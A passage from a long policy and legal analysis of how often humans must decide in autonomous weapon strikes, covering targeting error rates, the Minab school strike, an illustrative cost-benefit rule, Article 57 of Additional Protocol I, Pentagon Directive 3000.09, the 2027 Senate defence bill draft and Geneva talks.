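The same software can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Suppose it recognises 90% of military trucks and wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles as military. On a closed road with ten military trucks and one civilian vehicle, it marks an average of nine military trucks and 0.01 civilian vehicles, so about one marked vehicle in 900 is civilian. On an ordinary road with the same ten trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it marks an average of nine military trucks and ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of the marked vehicles are civilian.

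As with the Patriot's false alarms, a commander can learn little from an error rate without knowing what else is on the road. Boulanin and colleagues judged in 2020 that weapons without direct human supervision could be safe and reliable only in surroundings that the users knew in advance and could predict or control. The weapon must not be able to mistake civilians or friendly forces for targets, and the enemy must not be able to fool it with decoys.

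Camouflage causes a different kind of error, in which the software misses real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives against targets in the open. Missing a hidden tank does not itself harm civilians, and the figure does not show how often the software would attack the wrong thing. To protect civilians, his company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

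### Change since launch

A target that is lawful when a drone takes off may be unlawful by the time the drone strikes. If people arrive at random, the chance that at least one has arrived since someone last looked is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the time since that look and T is the average time between arrivals. Suppose someone comes near a truck every five minutes on average in the village and every ten hours on the closed road. A commander who accepts a 10% chance of an unseen arrival needs a fresh look every 32 seconds in the village and every 63 minutes on the road. The commander could therefore launch a forty-minute search of the road without looking again, but would have to monitor a search of the village almost constantly.

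The Pentagon requires a weapon to break off or ask for input if it runs out of time, but this deals with only part of the problem. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes the rule as "finger on the button" human control, yet the rule does not require a drone that is on schedule to ask anyone when a school bus stops beside its target.

The information may also have been out of date before launch. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them some time between 2013 and 2016. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by American newspapers, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded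 them in a tool not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, and the images they used were seven years old.

The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in mid-October 2026, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), so much of this account depends on unnamed officials. If the account is right, the missile's flight time hardly mattered. The attack could have scored well on Cook's test, which measures how long a weapon operates after humans can no longer stop it. A better test would also include the time since someone last checked what the building was.

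Planners may have had a chance to make such a check. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the military's targeting software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". A warning is a guidance point only if planners cannot ignore it, so the software would have to block the target until a named person had looked at a recent image and confirmed that the target was still military.

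Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggests that software could have helped by comparing old satellite photographs with new ones or by finding the school through an internet search. Reviewers who did not compare the photographs had little reason to doubt the target. A human would still have made the extra decision, but would have been more likely to see the new wall and the separate entrance.

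### Doubt about the target and doubt about the system

A radio call may resolve a pilot's doubt about a single target, such as whether a helicopter is Iraqi. But doubt about the targeting software affects every target it proposes, and a closer look at one of them may not resolve it.

Engineers could design a weapon to require human approval only when its software reports low confidence, but this works only if the reported confidence is justified. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time but rated its confidence at 90%, according to Air Force Times. A rule requiring approval only when confidence fell below 80% might hardly ever have sent a decision to a human. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

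In 2019 Cummings thought that computer vision based on machine learning was so unreliable in changing surroundings that humans still had to identify moving targets. For example, software had trouble recognising road vehicles, including a school bus and a fire engine, in unusual positions. Ukrainian forces now routinely use automatic target recognition, so her view is out of date in general, but the results still depend heavily on conditions. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven, an American targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

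These figures may not describe the software that armed forces use in late 2026. They also combine missed targets with mistaken targets, and only the mistaken ones lead directly to wrongful strikes. But they are a good reason to let the number of human decisions depend on the weather as well as the location.

A flaw in the system can also cause many mistakes at once. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that a flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical weapon. Consider two forces that each launch 1,000 drones:

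- In one force, each drone has a separate chance of 1 in 200 of striking the wrong target.
- In the other, there is a chance of 1 in 200 that conditions trigger a flaw that all the drones share, and then every one of them strikes the wrong target.

Both forces should expect five mistaken strikes per launch on average. The first force will rarely make more than twelve. The second will usually make none, but about once in 200 launches it will make 1,000.

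If a human checks the results of the second force's first ten strikes before releasing the other drones, that force's average falls from 5 to 10 × 1/200 = 0.05. The same pause would barely reduce the first force's average, because that force needs someone to check each target. The remedy for a possible shared flaw is therefore a decision early in the operation, provided that somebody can see what the first drones hit.

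Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing weapon could do before a human corrects it. This depends on how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes. A heavily loaded bomber therefore needs an earlier check than a small drone that can strike only once, even if both use the same software.

### Certifying targets and weapons beforehand

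Cummings wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions under which it stays legitimate. Engineers and the armed forces must also prove that the weapon can identify and attack such targets significantly better than humans could in similar circumstances, respond to unexpected events, and resist hacking.

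In 2019 she judged that the Tomahawk already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. It could fly more than 1,000 miles and hit within metres, and unlike a pilot, it did not get tired. She argues that if weapons for moving targets ever reach the same standard, armed forces will be obliged to use them. The important human decisions would then all come before launch.

Proving that a weapon meets such a standard takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a drone strikes the wrong target less than once in 200 attempts, testers would need 598 attempts in a row without a mistake. For a limit of one in 1,000, they would need 2,995. They would also need separate tests for snow, fog and crowded streets, because a good result in one setting does not guarantee a good result in another.

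Testers can still miss something obvious. Scharre recounts that a group of F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers the first time they crossed the international date line, a problem nobody had found in testing. In a later work, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, Cummings warns against relying only on simulations and asks governments to pay for physical test ranges and common methods of evaluation.

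Certification may be impossible if nobody can predict how a system will fail. For this reason, Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, wants to ban the use of generative AI to control or guide weapons until engineers can model and predict its false outputs, known as hallucinations. The ban would cover many of the agents that Davidovic describes if they guide weapons, no matter how many people approve the agents' proposals.

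The attack on the Minab school shows that certification can fail when information about the target is wrong. According to Cummings, the Tomahawk was suitable for fixed targets, and the military had an official database of them. The missile probably worked well, but the information about the building was wrong. A target's certificate should therefore expire after a set period, like the ceilings on Carey's map, and renewing it should require new evidence.

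### Two meanings of a large threat

People often cite high stakes to argue either that a human has to decide or that a machine has to react, usually because they are thinking of different harms. The risk that a threat will do great harm before the weapon stops it favours fewer human decisions, because delay is dangerous, while the risk that the weapon will do great harm by attacking the wrong target favours more.

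| | Little harm if the threat gets through | Great harm if the threat gets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if the attack is wrong** | An uncrewed supply boat on an empty sea: few decisions, though there is time for more | A missile approaching a ship on an empty sea: few or none during the engagement |
| **Great harm if the attack is wrong** | A supply truck in a village: several decisions | An unidentified aircraft approaching a ship near an airline route: strong reasons both for and against delay |

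The crew of the USS *Vincennes* faced the last of these situations when they shot down an airliner in 1988. When both harms are great, it is better to change the situation than to argue about the number of decisions. A crew has more time to check what is approaching if their ship stays farther from the airline route or detects aircraft earlier.

In every case, the harm of letting a threat through means the harm that this particular truck, aircraft or missile would do, not the harm of losing the war.

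Chapa, writing in Providence, found only one commitment to a human in the loop in all of the Pentagon's strategy and policy, and it covers nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cites a report that presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms.

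The two kinds of harm help explain the exception. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people and start a war that kills many more. If it would kill 100 million, and the chance of a mistake were one in a million each time someone considered a launch, a check that caught half of such mistakes would save an average of 50 lives each time.

Waiting also does less harm than the size of a nuclear attack suggests. Unlike a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile, a retaliatory launch cannot stop warheads that are already on their way. Delay matters mainly if the attack would destroy the country's ability to respond, but American missile submarines at sea would probably survive. The main argument for deciding quickly is that a president who waited might lose the missiles on land, but this supports warning the president sooner and only weakly supports letting a machine decide.

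The word "informing" extends the American commitment to the people who interpret the warning, so a president who approved a launch based on a computer alert that no one had checked would not satisfy it. American policy makes no such promise about who gathers or selects the evidence for other weapons.

### A rule for adding guidance points

A simple rule can combine most of these factors. It is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented. Add the nth guidance point if

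p × H × d × (1 − d)^(n−1) > (1 − p) × c × M

- p is the chance that the weapon is about to strike a wrong target.
- H is the harm of striking that target.
- d is the chance that a human at a guidance point catches the error.
- c is the chance that the check lets a real threat through, because time runs out or the human wrongly refuses.
- M is the harm that results if the threat gets through.

The left side is the harm that the nth check prevents on average. A second check helps only if the first one missed the error, so the formula multiplies by (1 − d) for every earlier check. The right side is the harm that a check causes on average when the target is real. A force should keep adding guidance points until the next one would cause more harm than it prevents.

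| | In a town | At sea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong target (p) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Harm of striking it (H) | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that a human catches the error (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a check lets a real threat through (c) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Harm if the threat gets through (M) | 1 | 200 |
| Gain from the first check | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gain from the second | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Gain from the third | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
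| Gain from the fourth | 0.0625 | 0.00625 |
| Cost of each check | 0.09 | about 60 |
| Guidance points | 3 | 0 |

In the town, a drone is about to attack a truck, and striking the wrong vehicle would be ten times as bad as letting the truck escape. The first three checks prevent more harm than they cause, but the fourth does not. One person could compare the target with a second source, another could look for civilians nearby, and the operator could look again just before the drone dives.

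The rule slightly overstates the loss from later checks, because a threat that has already escaped at the first check cannot escape again at the second. Correcting for this lowers the loss in the town from 0.09 to 0.081 for the second check, 0.073 for the third and 0.066 for the fourth. The gain from the fourth check is 0.0625, which is less than the loss, so the answer is still three checks.

If a missile is approaching a ship and a human check has a 30% chance of letting it through, the expected harm from checking is about 1,200 times the expected benefit. A human decision during the engagement would be worthwhile only if it let through fewer than about one in 4,000 real missiles.

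But people still have decisions to make. When the captain chooses the gun's mode an hour before the attack, c is close to zero, so even a small gain justifies a check. After the engagement, the captain could also decide whether to leave the gun on automatic for the next one.

### Where the rule can mislead

The biggest practical difficulty is that people often do not know p. The number of guidance points in the town changes a great deal if only this estimate changes:

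| Chance of a wrong target | Guidance points |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 4 |

A commander who believes the chance is 1% when it is 10% would remove all three checks. Past results can lead to this mistake. NATO struck about 900 targets in the 1999 campaign, and Hamre (1999), the US deputy defence secretary, testified that the embassy was the only case he knew of where planners had put a legitimate target in the wrong building. One such error in about 900 targets would be an average rate of about 0.1%.

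But the CIA had proposed the embassy target, and Tenet (1999) acknowledged in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* that the agency had no guidelines for the officers involved in targeting and no procedure for making sure they examined the choice properly. A reviewer who knew this would have had good reason to assume a higher than average chance of error for this target and ask for more checks.

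The rule also assumes that each reviewer has an independent chance to catch the error. If the second and third reviewers in the town always agree with the first, they catch no additional errors, and only one guidance point is worth having. If all three rely on the same wrong database, as the reviewers in the embassy case did, d is zero and adding more reviewers does not help.

Even with correct estimates, the rule does not determine whether to attack at all. In the town, it would assign eight guidance points to a targeting program that was wrong three times in four, when the sensible course is not to use the program. At sea, it would require no check even if the object on the radar had a 50% chance of being an airliner, because the gain of 25 would be less than the cost of 30. Most people would reject that result. If the ship could detect the object early enough to reduce c from 0.3 to 0.05,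 the cost would fall to 5 and the rule would require three checks. In such a case, the captain's first duty is to get that extra time.

Someone also has to choose H and M, usually a member of the attacking force. If the commander counted harm to the townspeople at half its value, H would be 5 instead of 10 and the number of guidance points would fall from three to two. This would look like a calculation, but it would depend on a judgement about how much the townspeople matter. Anyone who uses such a rule should publish the values or let someone outside the operation set them.

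Finally, the rule depends only on consequences. A supporter of the dignity argument would want a human to consider the people aboard an enemy ship before a weapon killed them, even if doing so never prevented a mistake.

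## Whether the law of war requires a human decision for each engagement

Neither treaties nor customary law mentions autonomous weapons, as the legal scholar McFarland points out in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*. Lawyers must therefore work out from older rules how often a human must decide. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies two of the treaty's articles as particularly relevant: Article 51, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Article 57, which lists the precautions an attacker must take.

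### What Article 57 says

Article 57 begins with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. It then requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to respect proportionality, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.

Under the same article, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but the rule does not specify who must stop it. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so, according to the text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A speaker at a roundtable in Sanremo, in proceedings from IIHL (2021), an institute for humanitarian law, described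 all the duties of precaution in much the same way. The speaker saw no reason to restrict them to senior commanders, so a lieutenant who can stop the drones must do so.

This wording does not explicitly require a human to approve each engagement. But the duties apply to "an attack", and the treaty defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition covers both a ship's gun in automatic mode and a drone that searches for and attacks tanks. It does not specify how long one attack may last or how many targets it may include.

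The treaty adds little to the existing rules of naval and air warfare when fighting at sea or in the air does not affect civilians on land. It requires each side to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses but does not specify who must take them. Article 57 therefore gives less guidance to a captain on the open sea who lets a Phalanx gun fire at missiles than to a commander who sends drones over a village.

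### Which states the treaty binds

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, according to Wikiwand's article on the treaty. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed.

States that have not ratified Additional Protocol I still have to obey customary law, which comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* notes that the ICRC's study of customary law includes the main duties of precaution. According to the ICRC's casebook, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply in civil wars. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) accept that Article 57 of the Protocol reflects custom, although both worked at the US Naval War College and oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. Neither the United States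 nor Iran had ratified the Protocol when an American missile hit the school in Minab, so the duty to verify that target came from customary law.

If an attacker doubts whether a school or a house is serving a military purpose, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Schmitt and Thurnher report that lawyers disagree about whether this presumption is also customary law.

### One attack or ten

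Suppose ten enemy tanks are scattered across farmland. A commander orders a launcher to release ten loitering munitions over 108 minutes, one every twelve minutes. Each munition finds a tank and strikes it without further approval. No civilians are nearby when the operation starts. Six minutes later, after the first munition has struck, a family of six arrives at a farmhouse beside one of the remaining tanks.

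If the whole operation is one attack, the commander must verify the targets and weigh the expected harm before the first release, and a single decision may cover all ten munitions. If each strike is an attack, the commander must do this for each of the ten, and would still have nine decisions to make when the family arrives.

In declarations, the United Kingdom, Australia, Belgium and Spain state that they judge military advantage by the attack as a whole and not by isolated parts of it. This gives some support to the idea of one large attack, because it implies that one attack can have several parts. The four states do not specify in these declarations how many parts an attack can have or how far apart they can be.

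Article 51 limits this kind of grouping by prohibiting bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single one. If three military trucks had stopped in the village on the supply convoy's route, a commander could not bombard the whole village to destroy them. But drones that each pick out one truck might not break this rule, because they aim at the trucks separately.

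The United States takes a more permissive view of places that are entirely military. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for treaty talks, it compared an autonomous weapon that stays inside an enemy headquarters complex to artillery shelling an area. Farmland with ten tanks and a few houses falls somewhere between a headquarters and a village.

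How a commander counts attacks can also change whether a strike is proportionate. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that in intense fighting it would generally be reasonable to accept one civilian death for the destruction of a tank. Suppose the strike beside the farmhouse would probably kill four members of the family. Four deaths for one tank is well above that figure if the strike counts as a separate attack, but if it counts as part of a single attack on ten tanks, the ratio is four deaths for ten tanks, which is below it.

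The farmhouse example shows why the campaign group Article 36 (2016) worries about armed forces stretching the word "attack". A larger attack offers more military advantage to weigh against any particular death. The duty to minimise harm provides some protection even if the whole operation counts as one attack. The law may require the commander to wait until the family leaves, or to hit that tank with a smaller warhead, if either is possible.

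### What happens when the family arrives

The duty to cancel or suspend applies however the commander counts the attacks. If surveillance drone video shows the family and the commander can stop the launcher, the commander must prevent any strike that would now cause excessive harm.

Without the video, no one would know the family had arrived. The duty of constant care should stop a commander from taking advantage of this by not looking. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* explains that the law generally requires more care when an operation is more dangerous for civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher think that an attacker must use an extra drone to help identify targets if feasible, but not if the drone is needed more urgently elsewhere or the risk of losing it is too great. A commander with a spare surveillance drone would therefore probably have to keep watching the farmland.

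The number of attacks matters most when the commander loses information. Suppose the video fails after five minutes, but the commander can still stop the launcher. If the operation is one attack, the commander has already made the required decision and may be able to let it continue. If nine attacks remain, the commander must do everything feasible to verify each new target. There would be little basis for doing that without the video, so losing it would be a strong reason to stop.

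A munition may be impossible to recall after launch. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, notes that the same is true of some missiles and artillery shells. The British declaration would not oblige anyone to recall a munition when that is impossible. This could benefit a force that buys weapons nobody can stop, but Jensen closes part of that loophole by holding autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than the law sets for artillery shells. In Jensen's view, all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from their own sensors, and the state should test this ability before using them.

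### Judgement before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law requires human judgement, but not at the moment of engagement. People exercise that judgement when they program the weapon and when a commander sends it into battle. With some weapons, they can also change the settings during the mission.

For example, the staff could program each munition to hold its fire if the estimated number of civilian deaths is more than one. The staff would have judged how many civilian deaths destroying a tank could justify, and the software would only apply that judgement. If the commander thought that destroying a tank did not justify even one civilian death, and nobody could change the setting, the commander would have to use a different weapon. The legal test is whether it was reasonable to launch this weapon, with these settings, in this place.

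This argument permits one decision for several strikes, but Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the decision becomes less reasonable as time passes. A decision that was reasonable for the second munition could be reckless for the tenth. If civilians come near the tanks once every two hours on average, at random times, the chance that someone has come is about 10% after twelve minutes and 59% after 108 minutes.

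They also derive a stricter limit from the duty to choose the least harmful weapon. An attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would harm fewer civilians, would be as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. In some cases, this amounts to a duty to have a human approve each strike. If the drones over the convoy's village trail fibre-optic cables, an operator has time to check all three trucks. If those checks would protect villagers without letting military trucks escape, sending the drones without the checks would be unlawful. The law would be less clear if the operator would also refuse many correct strikes.

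### Whether a machine can take the precautions

Jensen goes further than Schmitt and Thurnher. After examining Article 57 clause by clause, Jensen concludes that it requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. On this reading, a future weapon could comply if it could verify targets and judge proportionality well enough. Jensen thinks the law should require the "best application possible" of its rules, not the best that humans can manage.

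People could still be responsible. Jensen reads "those who plan or decide" broadly, to include commanders at every level and the people who develop, review and approve weapons. The treaty negotiations support part of this reading. Switzerland wanted only senior commanders to bear the duties, because it feared the wording would burden junior officers. But most delegations wanted a single rule that also covered officers making decisions in close combat.

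The delegations were arguing about which people should have these duties. Their disagreement is better evidence that many people share the duties than that a machine can carry them out. McFarland insists that people bear the burden of compliance. Jensen could accept this and reply that a commander meets the burden by choosing a weapon that performs the analysis well. But that would still require a human decision, because the commander would have to judge whether the weapon could do so in that particular place.

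Jensen also uses an example from Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting. An F-16 pilot bombs an enemy position in bad weather and cannot see the target clearly. The pilot has gathered no intelligence and made no legal assessment, and relies on the aircraft's computer and on a team, including a lawyer, that approved the target earlier. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who applies the law. However, the team had examined that specific target, whereas nobody has examined the tank that a munition will find in ninety minutes.

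### The case for a fresh judgement

Critics of these views rely mainly on proportionality. Human Rights Watch, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, argues that weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes more than "a balancing of quantitative data". The ICRC, in a statement Jensen quotes, says the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make "context-specific judgements".

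Military advantage can change during an operation. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves note that destroying a tank that is firing at friendly troops is worth more to an attacker than destroying one far from the front, and that judging advantage generally requires a case-by-case decision. Suppose that after six strikes the crews of the other four tanks have fled. Destroying an empty tank may still have some value, but perhaps not enough to justify killing anyone in the farmhouse. The number that the staff programmed two hours earlier would not reflect the change.

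Engineers could program the weapon to lower the number when it detects a crew leaving. But the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, doubts that software can learn proportionality from examples. The examples would have to be labelled precisely as proportionate or not, and the legal terms are vague, perhaps deliberately. The vagueness leaves room for expert judgement and lets others challenge a commander's decision later.

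Schmitt and Thurnher reply that humans also face unexpected events, and that the law requires them to be reasonable, not perfect. This is a good defence of a commander surprised by events five minutes after launch, but a weaker one for a commander who could have looked again during the next hour and did not.

The argument from proportionality therefore supports a new judgement whenever the situation may have changed in an important way, but not for every engagement. When Work's cluster weapon releases forty warheads that strike within seconds, a person making a second decision would have no new facts to consider. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* similarly concludes that the law requires a reasonable human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, but leaves open the question of where.

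### McFarland's test

McFarland argues that people must be able to intervene in an autonomous attack enough to fulfil the duties they already have. To do so, they need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does.

On the farmland, a commander with live video and a way to stop every munition could pass this test after approving the operation only once. If the video fails, the commander may not know there is a reason to stop the munitions, and if the stop command fails, the commander can see the family but cannot protect it. An operator who approves all ten strikes might still fail the test if the only information comes from the software that chose the targets.

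McFarland recognises that armed forces often tolerate less control than this. They cannot steer every missile in flight, and they leave mines unattended for long periods. McFarland therefore suggests treating human intervention as a way to manage the risk that a weapon will break the law. The risks include software that fails in situations its developers did not plan for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop. When the risk is lower, people may need less information or less power to intervene.

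The weakness of this test is that "sufficient" is imprecise. McFarland admits that it is hard to quantify how much intervention the law requires. One lawyer might accept video of the farmland every half hour, while another might demand continuous video.

### The reading each requirement needs

| Requirement | What the law would have to mean |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Each engagement is a separate attack, and a human must decide on each one shortly before it happens |
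| Accountability | People may decide on several engagements together before launch, if that decision is reasonable |
| Graded | People must make more decisions where civilians face more risk and further checks are feasible |

The authorisation requirement is the hardest to find in existing law, because it depends on both that each of the ten strikes is an attack and that Article 57 requires a separate decision for each attack. Even if the first claim is right, Article 57 does not clearly prevent a commander from deciding on all ten strikes in one order. The commander would have to know enough about each target, which may be possible if the tanks are parked in the open and impossible if the munitions have to search for them. States could still write a stricter rule into a new treaty.

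A requirement for human accountability fits the text more easily than a requirement for human authorisation of each attack, but naming someone who will answer for the strikes is not enough to comply with Article 57. That person, or someone else in the chain of command, must also verify the targets and weigh the expected harm beforehand.

The graded requirement fits the wording best, because what is feasible and how much care is necessary depend on circumstances. The duties are still binding. Queguiner argues in the ICRC's journal that the rules on precautions set clear standards of conduct even though their wording is flexible. But the rules do not specify how many decisions are required, and two reasonable commanders could arrive at different numbers.

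The law also leaves open where one attack ends, how often a commander must reassess the attack, and whether a machine's estimate can replace a human judgement of proportionality. Jensen reports that states disagree about how much human control the law requires. The word "feasible" is also uncertain. The British declaration defines it as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. If a force buys munitions without a data link, its commanders can truthfully say that they could not have stopped the strike beside the farmhouse. They might still be accountable for launching those munitions under the duty to choose the least harmful weapon, but only if a better one was available.

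## Which requirement governments and AI companies have written down

Because the law of war does not settle how often a human must decide, much depends on the rules that governments and companies write for themselves. The three requirements differ on the drone that searches a valley road for tanks. It strikes any tank it finds without a human approving the strike, and the commander who sent it answers for the results. The accountability requirement permits this, the authorisation requirement forbids it, and the graded requirement permits it on some roads but not others.

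### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

This rule requires weapons to be built so that people can exercise judgement, but a crew could have that opportunity and not use it. The judgement could concern a particular target, the decision to launch or the weapon's settings. Horowitz thinks an informed decision to launch satisfies the rule. The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify how many times a person must decide.

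A separate rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This is closer to an accountability requirement, but it does not specify which of them is accountable for a particular strike.

The directive is more exact about which weapons need senior review. A weapon can skip it if it is:

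- semi-autonomous, so that an operator selects the targets;
- supervised by an operator and used to defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as it targets objects and not people;
- supervised by an operator and used to defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- limited to non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming.

A ship's Phalanx gun therefore needs no senior review, but the drone over the valley road does, because it selects its own targets and is used to attack. A sentry gun that chose which people to shoot would also need review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve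 it before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

The officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use. If the force later launches 1,000 of these drones, six approvals by four people cover every strike. The officials make a real decision in the review, but they know nothing about the tractors on a particular road.

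The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that nobody supervises after launch, and the directive lets officials approve them. Its standard is a matter of degree, and the Pentagon decides what degree is enough. Some descriptions of the directive make it sound stricter than it is. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says that, in practice, commanders and operators must be able to understand a weapon, intervene and override it when necessary, which may be how American forces like to work.

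The 2023 version was still in force in mid-2026. In July Just Security called for an update to its definitions, and senators were trying to write its review process into law.

### The Senate committee's text

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft keeps the directive's vague word "appropriate", but it changes "allow" to "ensure", which matters more. If an operator approved 1,000 targets without examining any of them, the directive could still be satisfied as long as the display and the schedule had allowed the operator to think. The Senate text would also require the Pentagon to ensure that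 the operator did think.

The committee also wants weapons designed and used so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This phrase can be read in two ways. "Ultimate" responsibility could mean making the last decision before a strike, or it could mean being the person who finally has to answer for it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe the aim of Senator Mark Kelly's provision as keeping human authority over lethal force, which suggests the first meaning. The detailed duties fit the second meaning better, because none of them requires a human to approve each target. Weapons would have to:

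- allow human operators to supervise them and give those operators enough data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and a fail-safe that permits manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The first two duties concern oversight and the third serves accountability. The drone over the valley road could meet all of them while its link works. If the enemy jams the link, the drone's compliance depends on whether a weapon only has to have these features or must keep them working throughout its flight. The stricter reading would rule out many weapons already in use, including the radar-homing missile that nobody supervises after launch. The committee probably did not intend this, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

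Recording the logic of target selection may be difficult. A program with fixed rules can list the rule it applied, but an image classifier's record of the image and its confidence may not explain why it misidentified a tractor as a tank. Such a record would still help investigators.

The draft would also create a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss can be as useful as an accident. If an operator stops a drone just before it dives on a bus, the force learns about the software's weakness without anyone dying. But like the database of mishaps that Deveraux proposes, the repository would not impose consequences. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the framework would give investigators a good deal of information about a strike but would not determine who must answer for it.

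Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. In its budget request for the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

The drafters wrote an absolute rule for nuclear weapons, banning AI from any decision to launch, so they could have written one for other weapons too. They chose instead to require accountability, supported by supervision, with a graded standard of judgement. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

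Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's was still the committee draft. Aviation Week (2026) reported in *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* that both chambers released new versions on 8 December. The House committee called its 4,110-page bill final, but Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation, including money to keep the government open.

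The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on how much autonomy uncrewed ships must have and another on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Congress had enacted neither version by that date, so the committee's framework was not yet law and the Pentagon could still change its own directive.

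### The draft text in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a formal expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft. One of them is that humans cannot delegate responsibility for obeying the law to machines. This is an accountability requirement, and governments that disagree about much else have accepted it.

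The later draft text goes further. When the group met in March 2026, several states wanted a binding duty of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at every stage from a weapon's design to its use. More than seventy states supported either this wording or "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute article.

This phrase would not require a person to authorise every strike, though supporters of a treaty often talk as if the treaty would. "Context-appropriate" means that the standard varies with the situation. A commander could argue that a weapon searching an empty road for forty minutes needs only a launch order and good limits, while one searching a village needs a person to approve each target. The phrase adds the word "control" to the American standard, so a person must be able to affect what happens in a strike as well as think about it.

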